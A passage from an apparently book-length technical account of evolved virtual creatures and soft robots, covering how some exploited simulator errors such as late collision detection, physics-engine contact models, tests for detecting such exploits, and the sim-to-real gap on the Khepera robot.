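Ventrella's *Sexual Swimmers* describes a different problem. In many runs, the whole population died out before anything significant evolved. An excellent swimmer could also die without offspring because it was born far from food or failed to attract a mate. A system that scored swimming would have copied that swimmer wherever it was born. In one run, a group of inefficient swimmers, whose limbs probably got in the way, lived alongside a streamlined group. The two groups did not interbreed because they preferred different mates.

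Turk's *Sticky Feet* uses simpler rules. Its creatures are point masses joined by springs that lengthen and shorten rhythmically. They crawl over a flat surface by gripping with one end while the other slides. One point is the creature's mouth and another is its heart. When one creature's mouth comes close enough to another's heart, the program removes the victim and copies the victor, mutating one copy in ten.

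Turk reports no exploits or unintended behaviour. His creatures evolved much as he might have hoped, with mouths that swung from side to side, hearts that trailed on a tail and sensors that steered them towards prey.

The rules leave little room for an exploit like the cannibals'. Each capture removes one creature and adds one, so a lineage grows when it captures an outsider but not when it captures one of its own. The program also puts each new copy in a random place, so a parent cannot wait beside its young. Opposite edges of the world join, so there is no boundary to run along.

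Movement uses no energy in this world, so creatures can move without exploiting an energy leak. Limits on the length and rhythm of the springs restrict the creatures' speed instead. Turk suggests a more realistic energy model as future work, which would need a rule for how much energy a birth uses.

Without a score, Turk also needed another way to check for progress. From each of 100 runs, he took the most common creature at 500,000 time steps and the most common at 2 million. He put 50 copies of each into the same world and counted how often each type captured the other. The later creature won 87 contests, the earlier one won 11, and two were ties.

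### Scored creatures with legs and springs

Experimenters still use a score in some three-dimensional worlds. In *Evolving Vestibular Bipedal Locomotion with Spring-Mass Tetrahedra*, Ventrella evolved two-footed creatures made of springs to follow a moving target. The score rewarded closeness to the target and time spent upright, and penalized strong spring forces.

Some unstable early creatures bounced around near the target and scored well by luck. The program tested each creature only once, so a lucky score could have kept it among the parents for the rest of the run. Ventrella lowered every existing score by 0.0001 with each new test, so a lucky 0.8 would fall to 0.3 after 5,000 tests. He expected the simplest two-footed body to walk, but it almost always hopped, which he did not treat as a fault.

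Chaumont and Adami (2011), in *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*, bred block creatures to reach one piece of food after another, and hoped eventually to found a self-sustaining population with them. Several unintended strategies appeared. Before each trial, a routine screened out creatures that travelled by falling over. When all the food lay roughly ahead, creatures evolved to go forward without using their sensors, so Chaumont and Adami placed food in opposite directions. Other creatures jumped violently at random and sometimes landed near the food.

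Without a limit, a bonus for distance travelled in any direction favoured fast creatures that steered badly. The main part of the score was the product of 1 + Δ over all time steps, where Δ was the distance in metres moved towards the food in each step. Over many small steps, this is roughly e raised to the sum of the Δ values.

In an example with four trials, food is 10 metres ahead, behind, left or right of the creature, which earns a bonus of 100 per metre travelled. A creature that ignores the food and always runs 5 metres forward gets a geometric average of about 277, slightly more than the 272 or so for one that moves 1 metre towards the food in every trial. Chaumont and Adami limited the bonus to the first metre, which reduces the runner's average to about 55 and leaves the other creature's unchanged.

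Chaumont and Adami also found that a very high score early in a run usually indicated a bad strategy, so they inspected the winners by eye. After five rounds of selection and changes to the score, one of their best creatures reached the first piece of food 99 per cent of the time and missed each later piece about 4 per cent of the time. They left the next step, a population that lives and breeds on the food it finds, to future work.

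## Cheney's soft robots: vibrating across the ground

Chaumont and Adami's foragers consisted of rigid blocks, like most virtual creatures since Sims. Nick Cheney, then at Cornell University, evolved soft robots that had no hinges or motors and moved by swelling and shrinking parts of their bodies. In some runs, the robots evolved into just a few cubes that vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor, using energy supplied by the simulated ground.

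### Muscle, soft tissue and bone

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) asked in *Unshackling Evolution* why evolved creatures had hardly become more complex in the two decades since Sims. One reason, they suspected, was that rigid parts limited what could evolve. They turned to voxel robots, soft bodies made of small deformable cubes, each of which can be a different material.

Each robot could contain up to four materials. Two are muscles that change volume by 20 per cent in a fixed rhythm, one swelling while the other shrinks. The other two are passive. One is a soft tissue that bends when its neighbours move, and the other is stiffer and works like bone. The robots have no sensors and no neural network to drive the muscles, so the arrangement of the materials determines how they move.

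The genotype is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network whose nodes compute functions such as sine waves and bell curves. To build a body, the program gives the network the coordinates of each position in a grid, usually 10 by 10 by 10, and its distance from the centre. One output determines whether the position holds a voxel, and the largest of four others determines its material. Neighbouring positions have similar coordinates, so they tend to get the same material, and the body forms in tissue-like patches. A bell curve in the network can make the body symmetrical, and a sine wave can make a pattern repeat.

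Cheney and colleagues compared CPPNs with a plain list of 5,000 numbers, five for each position in the grid. The bodies built from the list looked like random speckle, with neighbouring muscles often working against each other. They barely improved, and the CPPN robots did far better. In each run, a population of 30 evolved for 1,000 generations, and the score was the distance a robot's centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles.

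### Energy from the floor

The 2013 paper does not mention the exploit. The description comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

The simulator, VoxCAD, adjusted its time step to the body it was testing. It treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so evolution could lengthen the step by removing cells.

The genotype made it easy for a mutation to remove much of a body. A small change in the output that decided where voxels went could empty a whole region of the grid. When a body came out in several pieces, the program kept only the most central one, so a mutation that cut through a narrow neck could remove everything beyond it.

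Once a body had shrunk to a few cells, its lowest cells could sink into the ground between simulation steps, before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with a force based on their depth, although they had done no work to sink in. The body shot upwards, fell and sank in again.

An upward push does not carry a robot forward, so VoxCAD's friction probably explains the drift. A cell resting on the floor stays put until the sideways force on it exceeds a fixed fraction of the force pressing it down. A vibrating body presses hard on the floor at one moment and hardly at all the next. If it leans or swells in one direction while its grip is weak, it slides that way and stays there when the grip returns. The score counted only distance, so sliding earned as much as walking the same distance.

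### How much a late collision can add

As with the penalty springs in Sims's simulator, a late collision can add at most (ωh)² times the kinetic energy a cell has when it hits the floor, where h is the time step and ω² is the contact stiffness divided by the cell's mass. Cheney's robots could raise this limit by lengthening h.

This illustration uses an ω of 1,000 per second, which is about the value for a 1-centimetre cube with the density of water and the stiffness of very soft rubber (0.1 megapascals). These figures are not measurements of Cheney's robots.

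| Time step | Depth reached at 1 metre per second | Largest gain per contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.1 mm | 1% |
| 0.2 ms | 0.2 mm | 4% |
| 0.5 ms | 0.5 mm | 25% |
| 1 ms | 1 mm | 100% |

Ordinary losses would cancel out the energy gain at the shortest time step, but at the longest a cell could leave the floor with twice the energy it had when it landed.

These are upper limits, because they assume that the program computes the rest of the bounce exactly. According to Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, VoxCAD works out a cell's new momentum from the forces and then uses that momentum to move the cell. Unlike explicit Euler in Sims's swimmers, this method does not add energy at every step when a spring stays attached. But when a cell keeps hitting and leaving the floor, the result depends on how deep the cell is when the program first detects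 the contact.

With the cube above, no damping and a step of 1 millisecond, the cell happens to leave at exactly the speed it arrived at. With a step of 1.5 milliseconds, it leaves with between 36 per cent less energy and 56 per cent more. Averaged over all depths, it gains only about 7 per cent. But a body whose rhythm repeatedly brought its cells down at favourable depths would gain much more, and selection favours such bodies.

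### The published time-step rule

There is a discrepancy between the two accounts of the simulator. The 2020 collection has the step depend on the number of cells. Hiller and Lipson's paper, which Cheney and colleagues cite for the simulator, bases it on the stiffest bond between two neighbouring cells:

h < 1/(2πω_max),

where ω_max is the highest value of √(k/m) for any bond in the body. For the cube in the example, this keeps the step below 0.16 milliseconds and the largest gain below 2.5 per cent. A body of identical cubes could not lengthen its step by shedding some of them.

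Perhaps the exploit arose in a version of the code with a different rule. But the published rule could also have favoured small bodies, because of how VoxCAD treats unlike neighbours. It gives a bond between materials of stiffness E₁ and E₂ a combined stiffness of

2E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂),

which is never more than twice that of the softer material. The floor, however, pushes on each cell with the cell's own stiffness. A bony cell 100 times as stiff as the soft cells around it therefore meets a floor about 50 times as stiff as the stiffest bond in the body. The step is too long for that contact, and the largest gain rises from 2.5 per cent to nearly 130.

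In a large body, bony cells usually lie next to each other, and the stiff bond between them shortens the time step for the whole robot. A body of three or four cells can easily have only one bony cell, and so no such bond. This conjecture would explain how the time step could depend on the number of cells without the program counting them, but Cheney and colleagues do not give the stiffness of their materials.

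Hiller and Lipson knew that cells sank into the floor. A harder floor would have required a shorter time step in every simulation, and they wanted a simulator fast enough for automated design. They therefore accepted what they call significant penetration in some cases and judged the resulting behaviour appropriate. The compromise is reasonable for a single robot designed by an engineer, but riskier in an evolutionary run, which at Cheney's settings tests up to 30,000 bodies and keeps the ones that travel furthest.

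### Three repairs

Lehman and colleagues report that the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

Damping takes energy out of the bounce, though the collision still happens late. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2014) describes a simulator in which the user can set collision damping from 0, for none, to 1, at which a cell settles without bouncing. By the standard formula for a damped spring, a setting of about 0.11 removes half the energy at each contact, enough to cancel a doubling. It also removes half the energy when a robot that isn't exploiting the error jumps, lands and rebounds.

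The larger minimum size excludes the clumps of a few cells that had the longest time steps, but a medium-sized body could still have a time step that is too long. It also excludes any small robot that moves legitimately.

The new time-step calculation addresses the cause. If the program keeps ωh small for every cell that can touch the floor, no choice of body brings a large gain. Lehman and colleagues say the change reduced ground penetration but don't say it eliminated the problem, which is probably why the team also wanted the other two repairs.

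Cheney and colleagues do not compare runs before and after the repairs. The best sign that the repairs worked, though an indirect one, is that their published robots have spines, necks, legs and wings, which a handful of cubes cannot form.

### Gaits that broke no simulated law

Cheney and colleagues sorted the 2013 robots into six common types by how they moved. The L-Walker is blocky and bends at the corner of its L as if at a hinge. The Incher arches its back to pull its hind leg forward, then flattens itself and reaches ahead with its front legs. The Push-Pull shoves with a large hind leg and tips its head forward to drag itself along between shoves. The Jitter bounces its back section up and down, and the Jumper springs upright and steers its falls. The Wings robot sweeps two arms forward, then pushes them down and out to the sides. Rarer types trotted, galloped on stiffened legs or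 pulled themselves along with a trunk. One robot that had to cross a row of rings evolved teeth that hooked onto them.

All of this surprised people without breaking any law of the simulation. Cheney and colleagues asked several scientists to design a fast robot by hand from the same four materials, and nobody beat the evolved ones. They say too few people took part for firm conclusions, but a score that no human designer can match is not by itself a sign of cheating.

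A better check is to run the same body again with a shorter time step. If the step is ten times shorter, the most energy a late collision can add falls to a hundredth. A galloping robot should cover roughly the same distance as before, while one that gets its energy from floor collisions should move much more slowly. Another check is to switch off the muscles. A robot that keeps travelling must be getting its energy elsewhere. Comparing the muscles' work with the energy spent would catch smaller gains, but Sims did not publish such a comparison.

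The Jitter is the obvious candidate for such checks, though it is more likely a real gait. Its movement sounds like the exploit, and it appeared only when Cheney and colleagues penalised either size or muscle. A penalty on size favours the small bodies that the exploit needed. But the Jitter has a long body, often with a large back section, and it often consists mainly of one kind of muscle. A big block of muscle that swells and shrinks in one piece will bounce without the exploit, and robots built only from muscle could do little except bounce and jump. Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved robot along with the source code and settings, so anyone can check whether the Jitter is a real gait.

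### Penalties on body and muscle

The penalties were simple. Cheney and colleagues multiplied the distance by

1 − (amount used)/(maximum amount),

where the amount was the number of voxels, of muscle voxels or of connections between voxels. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 positions kept 60 per cent of its score under the voxel penalty.

The penalties changed the robots' bodies more than the distances they travelled. Robots with no penalty used the most voxels, and many were L-Walkers. When muscle was penalized, the evolved bodies had more passive tissue, and final fitness was significantly lower than with no penalty. Distances were otherwise broadly similar under all four rules. The penalties were meant to imitate physical demands on animals, such as the effort of carrying weight, and they produced more varied ways of moving.

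The voxel penalty could also have made the time-step exploit more attractive. A robot of ten voxels keeps 99 per cent of its distance under the penalty, while one of 900 keeps 10 per cent. If the program also gives the ten-voxel robot a longer time step, selection favours smaller bodies for two reasons, only one of which is related to walking. A minimum body size therefore matters more in an experiment that penalises voxels than in one that doesn't.

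### Squeezing out of a cage

In the next experiment, robots could exploit a loophole by being small, without any error in the physics. Cheney, Bongard and Lipson (2015), in *Evolving Soft Robots in Tight Spaces*, put each robot in a rigid cage with a round hole in every side. A robot could be up to 11 voxels wide, but the holes were 10 voxels across, with about 65 per cent of the area of the robot's largest possible face. A small enough robot could simply walk out.

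To prevent this, Cheney and colleagues made size a second objective alongside escape. They also scored escape by the number of voxels that got out rather than the share of the body, so a big robot halfway out could outscore a tiny one that had fully escaped. When they picked the best robot of each run, they excluded any without a cross-section 11 voxels wide in both directions.

The robots had 20 muscle cycles to get out through the hole. On average, the best robot from each run moved about 140 voxels through, and the most successful moved 611 of its 1,130. One robot folded in its sides and squeezed its entire body through, but it needed more than 20 cycles. Robots made of material ten times as soft moved more voxels through, about 174 on average, and were also larger.

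Some runs scored robots only on how far their furthest voxel ended up from the centre of the cage. Many of these robots uncurled and stuck an arm out through the hole while the rest of the body stayed inside. This was a good solution because the task was to reach. Taylor and Massey's creatures also gained distance by unfolding, but that was a loophole because their score was supposed to measure travel.

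The experiment had two technical weak points. First, VoxCAD normally checks only the surface voxels for collisions, which might have let a robot pass through the bars. Cheney and colleagues made the program check every voxel at every step, which could slow a simulation as much as sixfold. Second, the test was supposed to stop at the end of a muscle cycle, when every muscle was back at its resting size, but the time steps did not line up exactly with the cycle. A robot made of a single kind of muscle might therefore still have been slightly swollen when the program measured its reach. Cheney and colleagues suggest this may be one reason so many of the best robots used a single material.

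### Robots on land and in water

In *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*, Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017) added a simple model of water to VoxCAD and evolved both walkers and swimmers. They replaced the limits on muscle and body volume with separate objectives, so the search rewarded travelling far, using a small share of muscle and using few voxels. It favoured any robot that no other robot beat on all three together. As a side effect, a single passive cube that never moves can survive because it does as well as possible on muscle and voxel count, unless the program sets a minimum size.

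They repeated the search with five materials, whose stiffness ranged from 0.001 megapascals, softer than any useful rubber, to 10 megapascals. On land, robots travelled further as stiffness increased to 1 megapascal. At that stiffness, a body sags by about 1.5 per cent under its own weight, and the robots evolved legs and walked upright. At 0.1 megapascals, a body sags by 15 per cent or more, and the robots bounced and ran but needed a lot of material to hold themselves up.

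The softest robots collapsed, and the only distance they scored came from sprawling over the ground as they settled. This is a soft-bodied version of Sims's toppling tower. Corucci and colleagues point out that the other two objectives become misleading in this case. If no robot can walk, evolution can fill the bodies with passive material, and the resulting low muscle count could be mistaken for an unusually economical way of moving.

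In water the order reversed, and the softest robots swam fastest. Many evolved tentacles or flapping wings. Some of these were entirely passive and trailed behind the muscle, but still produced thrust. The simulated water resists each patch of the robot's surface in proportion to the square of its speed, but it has no inertia and forms no eddies. A real squid propels itself by squirting water out of a hollow body, but this produces no thrust in the simulation. Some of the fastest hollow swimmers were open at both ends, which reduced their drag. Corucci and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions about swimming to the simulated world.

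Some of the best swimmers made of the stiffest material knocked parts of their own bodies together and vibrated very fast. This could be a legitimate way to swim, although it resembles a combination of Sims's twitching swimmers and self-striking jumpers. Because drag grows with the square of speed, a paddle that moves quickly one way and returns four times more slowly gets four times as much push from the fast stroke as it loses on the way back. A collision is a good way to make one half of the stroke faster than the other. But the simulator can also add energy if it detects the collision late, and running these swimmers again with a shorter time step would show how much of their speed came from that.

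## Newer simulators: whether exploits persist

Physics engines no longer make some of the errors that Sims's swimmers exploited. Most robot simulators now use symplectic Euler integration. Like the method in Cheney's simulator, it does not let a vibrating part gain energy at every step. Collisions are still a problem. Tests published in 2026 found contact errors that can throw an object across a room, although those tests did not involve evolving creatures.

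### Five engines in 2015

In 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, the Open Dynamics Engine and PhysX in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. They described each model once and recreated it in every engine, using only simple shapes. MuJoCo, which they had built themselves, performed best in most of the tests that resembled robotics.

The tests for energy and momentum errors used a jointed humanoid floating without gravity or a floor. The energy test also ran with the humanoid's motors, joint limits and self-collisions switched off. MuJoCo's fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator kept the energy constant far better than the Euler methods, but that advantage disappeared in most of the models with contact.

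MuJoCo did worse on linear momentum. It describes a body by its joint angles, as Sims's published simulator did, and its total momentum drifted. In engines that tracked each part separately, total momentum hardly changed. The fault suggested earlier as an explanation for Hayles's paddle story therefore does occur in practice, but this result doesn't show that it occurred in Sims's runs.

PhysX and Havok stayed stable partly by ignoring Coriolis forces, which among other things make an irregular object tumble as it spins. Since Erez and colleagues did not take stability as a sign of accuracy, they ran each model with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond, then measured how far the results moved from that reference as the step grew. PhysX and Havok were the least consistent.

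In the hardest test, a simulated hand gripped a capsule while its arm swung around. The longest time step at which the hand kept its grip, in milliseconds, was 16 in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in the Open Dynamics Engine and 1/32 in Bullet. Erez and colleagues write that with longer steps, the engines were in effect simulating a different physics.

These figures describe software that has since changed. Bullet, for example, now uses joint coordinates by default.

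### Errors in current contact models

Physics engines differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the contact method. To isolate it, *Contact Models in Robotics* reimplemented several contact methods in a single code base and slid a cube across a plane. With the relaxed contact law used in MuJoCo and the robotics simulator Drake, the cube bounced and lost the wrong amount of energy. The error was proportional to the time step.

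*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* derives the reason. In the exact law, a sliding body stays on the surface. The basic relaxed law instead requires

vₙ + d/h = μvₜ,

where vₙ is the speed at which the body rises, vₜ its sliding speed, μ the friction coefficient, d the gap below it and h the time step. (The tutorial writes the second term more generally, and d/h is a common choice.) The body rises until the gap reaches hμvₜ, the distance given earlier for this artifact. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a body sliding at 2 metres per second would hover 1.6 centimetres above the floor at a step of 10 milliseconds, and 1.6 millimetres at a step of 1 millisecond.

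The contact can turn sliding into rising, but it cannot increase the body's total energy unless the engine is also correcting an overlap. This is because the engine chooses, from the velocities the relaxed law allows, the one closest to the body's motion without contact, using kinetic energy to measure the distance.

MuJoCo and Drake also soften contact, which causes creep, so a pen held between two fingers slowly slips no matter how hard the fingers press. Newer engines such as Simple and Kamino solve the exact contact law, but the tutorial still describes the softened law as the default choice for projects that need many fast simulations, as evolution does.

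In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three current simulators, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, with real objects and got mixed results. They filmed 22 kinds of experiment with motion-capture cameras and recreated 14 in the simulators, entering the measured physical properties and leaving all other settings at their defaults. In some sliding tests, the best simulators were closer to the average real run than a typical real run was.

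The simulators were much less accurate for impacts. For a bouncing rubber ball, even the best simulator's error was about 16 times the normal variation between real bounces. In Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls, one simulator transferred only about a fifth as much momentum as the real cradle, and another only about a quarter. The third produced no valid run.

Wang and colleagues also let an undamped pendulum swing for 3,000 recorded frames, or about 100 seconds. It lost 3.4 per cent of its energy in Isaac Sim and 2.2 per cent in Newton, and gained 4.1 per cent in Genesis. The gain in Genesis is small compared with the 48 per cent that explicit Euler added to a spring in one second, but a creature tested for long enough could still benefit from it.

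### A can thrown out of a basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger energy gain in a test of robot arms. The paper examines benchmarks that score a robot's control program, or policy, by how often it completes a task. In one trial, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift its 10 grams about 25 metres.

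Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to collision detection in PhysX 5.3.1. When computing the distance between two shapes, the engine treated triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as if they had no area. Some triangles in the basket's thin wall were below this size, so PhysX reported an overlap, typically 21.5 millimetres, between a can and a wall that were not touching. It then removed the overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

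To compare how engines respond to such an overlap, they placed the can in the basket at 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present.

| Engine and setting | Share of cans thrown out | Typical speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 |
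| MuJoCo, faster removal of overlaps | 42% | 1.99 |

Making the can ten times heavier in PhysX hardly helped. It left at 6.86 metres per second instead of 8.77, which means the engine gave it about six times as much energy.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the cut-off to less than a tenth of a square millimetre. With that value, the fault appeared in 0 of 100 new trials of one policy, down from 12, and in 1 of 100 trials of another, down from 10. Zhou and colleagues have not yet traced similar false contacts in the GPU version of PhysX.

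Zhou and colleagues do not report that any policy had learned to use the fault, which usually hurt performance. Across five tasks that involved containers, one policy failed in 40 trials where an object was thrown and succeeded in 19, sometimes because the can fell back into the basket. When they replayed these trials with a gentler separation, 21 of the failures became successes and 10 of the successes became failures.

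The fault does more harm than good on average, so it unfairly lowers benchmark scores. Evolution, however, discards the creatures the fault hurts and copies the ones it helps, so genes that made the lucky throws more likely could spread. Nobody has reported an evolved body that uses this fault, but one of its triggers is the size of a part, which a genotype can change.

MuJoCo had trouble with overlaps too. In LIBERO, another benchmark, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes had objects sunk into the floor or table, some by almost 4 centimetres. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but this hardly affected the scores because the objects came to rest before the robot moved. Sims's trial simulation in 1994 also let overlaps resolve before the test began.

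### Evolved bodies with learned controllers

On many newer platforms, a learning algorithm trains a controller for each new body, and evolution selects bodies by how well they perform after training. The search can try hundreds of controllers on every body, which gives it many chances to find an exploit.

Evolution Gym, which Bhatia and colleagues released in 2021, works this way with two-dimensional voxel robots. Soft bipeds like those of Meek and colleagues learned to run in it, although falling forward would also have scored.

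Gupta and colleagues' Unimal creatures, also from 2021, have bodies made of spheres and limbs and learn to move in MuJoCo. Le Goff and Hart (2021) note in *On the challenges of jointly optimising robot morphology and control* that evolution came to favour Unimal bodies that learned faster. A body with an easy exploit would also learn fast, so learning speed cannot be used to check for exploits.

Le Goff and Hart's robots could have wheels, joints and sensors. They had to reach a beacon that the sensors could detect, and the score depended only on their final distance from it. Each generation contained 20 bodies, and the stronger of two learning methods tried up to 200 controllers on each. With that method, the best robots had lost their joints after about seven generations in one arena and their sensors after about ten in another.

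A robot can find a beacon without sensors if the beacon stays in the same place, because the robot only has to learn the route. Chaumont and Adami's foragers took a similar shortcut until the experimenters moved the food. Le Goff and Hart regard the bodies as poor designs that the search settled on too early, and they report no physics exploit.

Le Goff and Smith (2024), in *Efficient and Diverse Generative Robot Designs using Evolution and Intrinsic Motivation*, used a score that is harder to raise with a single burst of energy. Each robot's score was the share of an arena's 64 squares that it visited in 20 minutes. A robot thrown across the arena in a straight line would enter at most 15 squares, or 23 per cent. To qualify for further training, robots with the team's main type of controller had to visit 40 per cent. The threshold for the comparison group was 20 per cent, so a single throw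 could have been enough. They chose this score to find bodies that could move and explore, not to prevent exploits.

### Differentiable simulators

A differentiable simulator computes the score and its slope, which is how much the score would change if the designer slightly lengthened a leg or strengthened a muscle signal. The designer can then adjust each of these values in the direction that raises the score, which may take far fewer simulations than evolution's random changes.

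Contact can make these slopes misleading. If a robot's foot misses a ball, moving the foot a millimetre closer still leaves the ball where it was, so the slope is zero and the designer can't tell from it that the foot should move closer.

Averaging over many slightly different trials doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a robot travels 5 metres if its foot clears a step and 1 metre if it trips. A slightly stronger swing would clear the step more often, which would raise the average distance. But in almost every trial, a tiny change in the swing doesn't change the distance, so the average of the slopes is still zero. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* describes estimators that correct for this by also comparing the scores.

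Even the sign of the slope can be wrong. Imagine a ball that moves down at speed v from height y, without gravity, and bounces back at the same speed. After time T its height is

vT − y,

so starting 1 centimetre higher leaves it 1 centimetre lower at the end. A simple simulator moves the ball in steps of length h and reverses its velocity at the first step that ends below the floor. If that happens after k of N steps, the final height is

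y + (N − 2k)hv.

A tiny change in y leaves k the same, so the computed slope is +1 when it should be −1. Shorter steps make the final height more accurate but never correct the slope. The tutorial describes a similar result for friction, where errors in the slope can persist however short the step is.

Some simulators smooth the contact law to obtain useful slopes, so that bodies push on each other slightly before they touch. The designer can then work out which way to move the foot, but a design can also score by pushing an object without touching it. Other methods avoid that risk by simulating hard contact and using the smoothed law only to compute the slope. The tutorial reports no design that exploited the smoothing.

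A correct slope would not rule out physics exploits either, because it is the slope of the simulated score. If a creature gains free energy by twitching faster, the slope points towards faster twitching.

### Three tests for a physics exploit

An experimenter who suspects a physics exploit can repeat the trial with a shorter time step or in another engine, or compare the energy a creature gains with the work its muscles do. None of these tests detects a measurement loophole such as Krčah's upside-down pole.

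If a creature gets its energy from collisions that the simulator detects late, as Cheney's vibrating robots did, halving the time step cuts the maximum energy it can gain per contact to a quarter. The controller should keep sending commands at the same rate so that the test changes only the time step.

Halving the time step once may not be enough to reveal an error. In the 2015 grasping test, Bullet needed a step of 1/32 of a millisecond, so the hand would have dropped the capsule at both 1 millisecond and half a millisecond, giving the same wrong result twice. Halving the step also doesn't reveal errors unrelated to step size, such as the free energy of PolyWorld's newborns.

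A shorter time step makes some errors worse. If PhysX removed the same false overlap of 21.5 millimetres in 2 milliseconds, the can would leave at almost 11 metres per second. Any large rise or fall in the score is therefore suspicious. But small differences can also build up during a long trial until even a gait that exploits no errors looks quite different, so Erez and colleagues compared short pieces of each run and restarted from the reference every time.

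The can test shows the value of checking a result in a second engine, because MuJoCo threw the can in only 5 per cent of positions at its default settings. With faster removal of overlaps, however, it threw the can in 42 per cent.

Two engines can also share an error. MuJoCo and Drake, for example, both use the relaxed law that lifts sliding bodies. A simulator's name may also not identify its solver. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that an experiment in Isaac Lab, a robot-training platform, may be running either PhysX or MuJoCo's solver, and that Newton offers several solvers, including MuJoCo's. An experimenter who moves a creature from MuJoCo to Newton may therefore be testing it in the same solver twice.

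Failure in the second engine does not prove an exploit either. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a metal cube slid on a turntable. Isaac Sim's error was about a sixth of the normal variation between real runs, while Newton's was 20 times that variation. A creature that relied on realistic sliding could do well in Isaac Sim and fail in Newton.

**Energy in against energy out.** On a floor that does not move, a creature's energy should obey

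ΔE ≤ W,

where ΔE is the change in its kinetic and stored energy and W is the work done by its muscles. Friction and drag normally make the left side smaller. The thrown can fails this test clearly, since it gained 2.4 joules while nothing was doing work on it.

Ordinary losses can mask smaller energy gains. If a creature's muscles supply 10 joules, friction removes 8 and a collision error adds 3, its energy rises by 5 joules and it passes the energy check. Tracking each contact separately would catch the error, because a motionless floor cannot return more energy than it received. Such tracking would still miss a body that rises because of the relaxed contact law, since the body gains height without gaining energy overall.

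Zhou and colleagues' detector uses speed instead of energy. It flags an object that suddenly moves more than 1.5 times as fast as a fall could explain, unless a body pushed by the robot accounts for the speed. The object's velocity must also change by at least 0.35 metres per second within 4 milliseconds, an acceleration about nine times that of gravity, so the detector would miss a swimmer that gained a little energy on each stroke. In the can task, engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags they checked were correct.

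After the detector flags a moment, the team replays the trial exactly up to a tenth of a second before it, then limits how fast the engine can separate the thrown object from its surroundings. The same brief limit changed no outcome in 133 unflagged trials. When the team kept a limit on throughout new trials, one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 per cent, although only two of the 20 original trials had contained a fault. Applying such a limit to a creature's whole trial could therefore make a legitimate gait look like an exploit.

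## Jakobi's Khepera and the Golem robots: evolved behaviour on real hardware

Running evolved behaviour on a physical robot is a stricter test than rerunning a creature with a shorter time step or in another engine, which only compares one simulation with another. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex ran evolved controllers on the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. In 2000, the Golem project 3D-printed entire evolved bodies and fitted them with motors. Most of these robots did roughly what they had evolved to do, but some did it much worse than in simulation.

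### Causes of the reality gap

Here, "reality gap" means the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments. They point out that the environments need not match exactly, because a robot can perform equally well in both if its behaviour copes with the differences.

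One cause of the gap between simulation and hardware is a simulator error that the design exploits, as the twitching swimmers did. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller exploiting such an error can endanger the robot and the people near it.

Other losses come from effects the simulator leaves out. In most simulators, a motor produces the commanded force instantly, but real motors lag. If a leg swings at 4 radians per second and its motor responds 50 milliseconds late, the leg is about 11 degrees behind where the controller expects it. Batteries also lose voltage under load, gears have play, and feet slip.

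Finally, two robots of the same model are never identical, because manufacturing is inexact and parts wear. If a small robot's wheels are 5 centimetres apart and one is 1 per cent larger than the other, the robot will turn by about 11 degrees per metre when both wheels spin at the same speed.

An engineer can repair a faulty physics engine or add a motor delay to the model, but no single simulation is right for every copy of a robot, so the controller has to tolerate the differences between copies. The causes also overlap. A simulator's omission of slipping, for example, becomes an exploit if selection favours bodies that would slip badly on a real floor.

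### Three levels of noise

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested whether adding random noise to a simulation helps controllers evolved in it work on a real robot, the Khepera. This robot is a cylinder 5.8 centimetres across, with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects or measure light. The team measured how the real sensors and wheels behaved, fitted equations to the results and used those equations in a simulation that advanced in steps of a tenth of a second. The robot's body was fixed, and only its neural network controller evolved.

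In one task, the robot had to cover ground in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cylinders. The score was

F = V(1 − √D),

where V is the total speed of the wheels and D is the size of the summed difference between their speeds. Left and right turns cancel in D, so a robot that turned both ways scored better than one that always turned left. In the other task, the robot had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena.

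The team evolved controllers with no noise, with random errors of the size they had measured on the real robot, and with errors twice that size. They made five runs at each level for each task, 30 in all, and loaded the resulting networks onto the Khepera. They then gave each controller two marks out of 10, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot matched it. These are the averages:

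| Noise in simulation | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Light: quality | Light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Measured level | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

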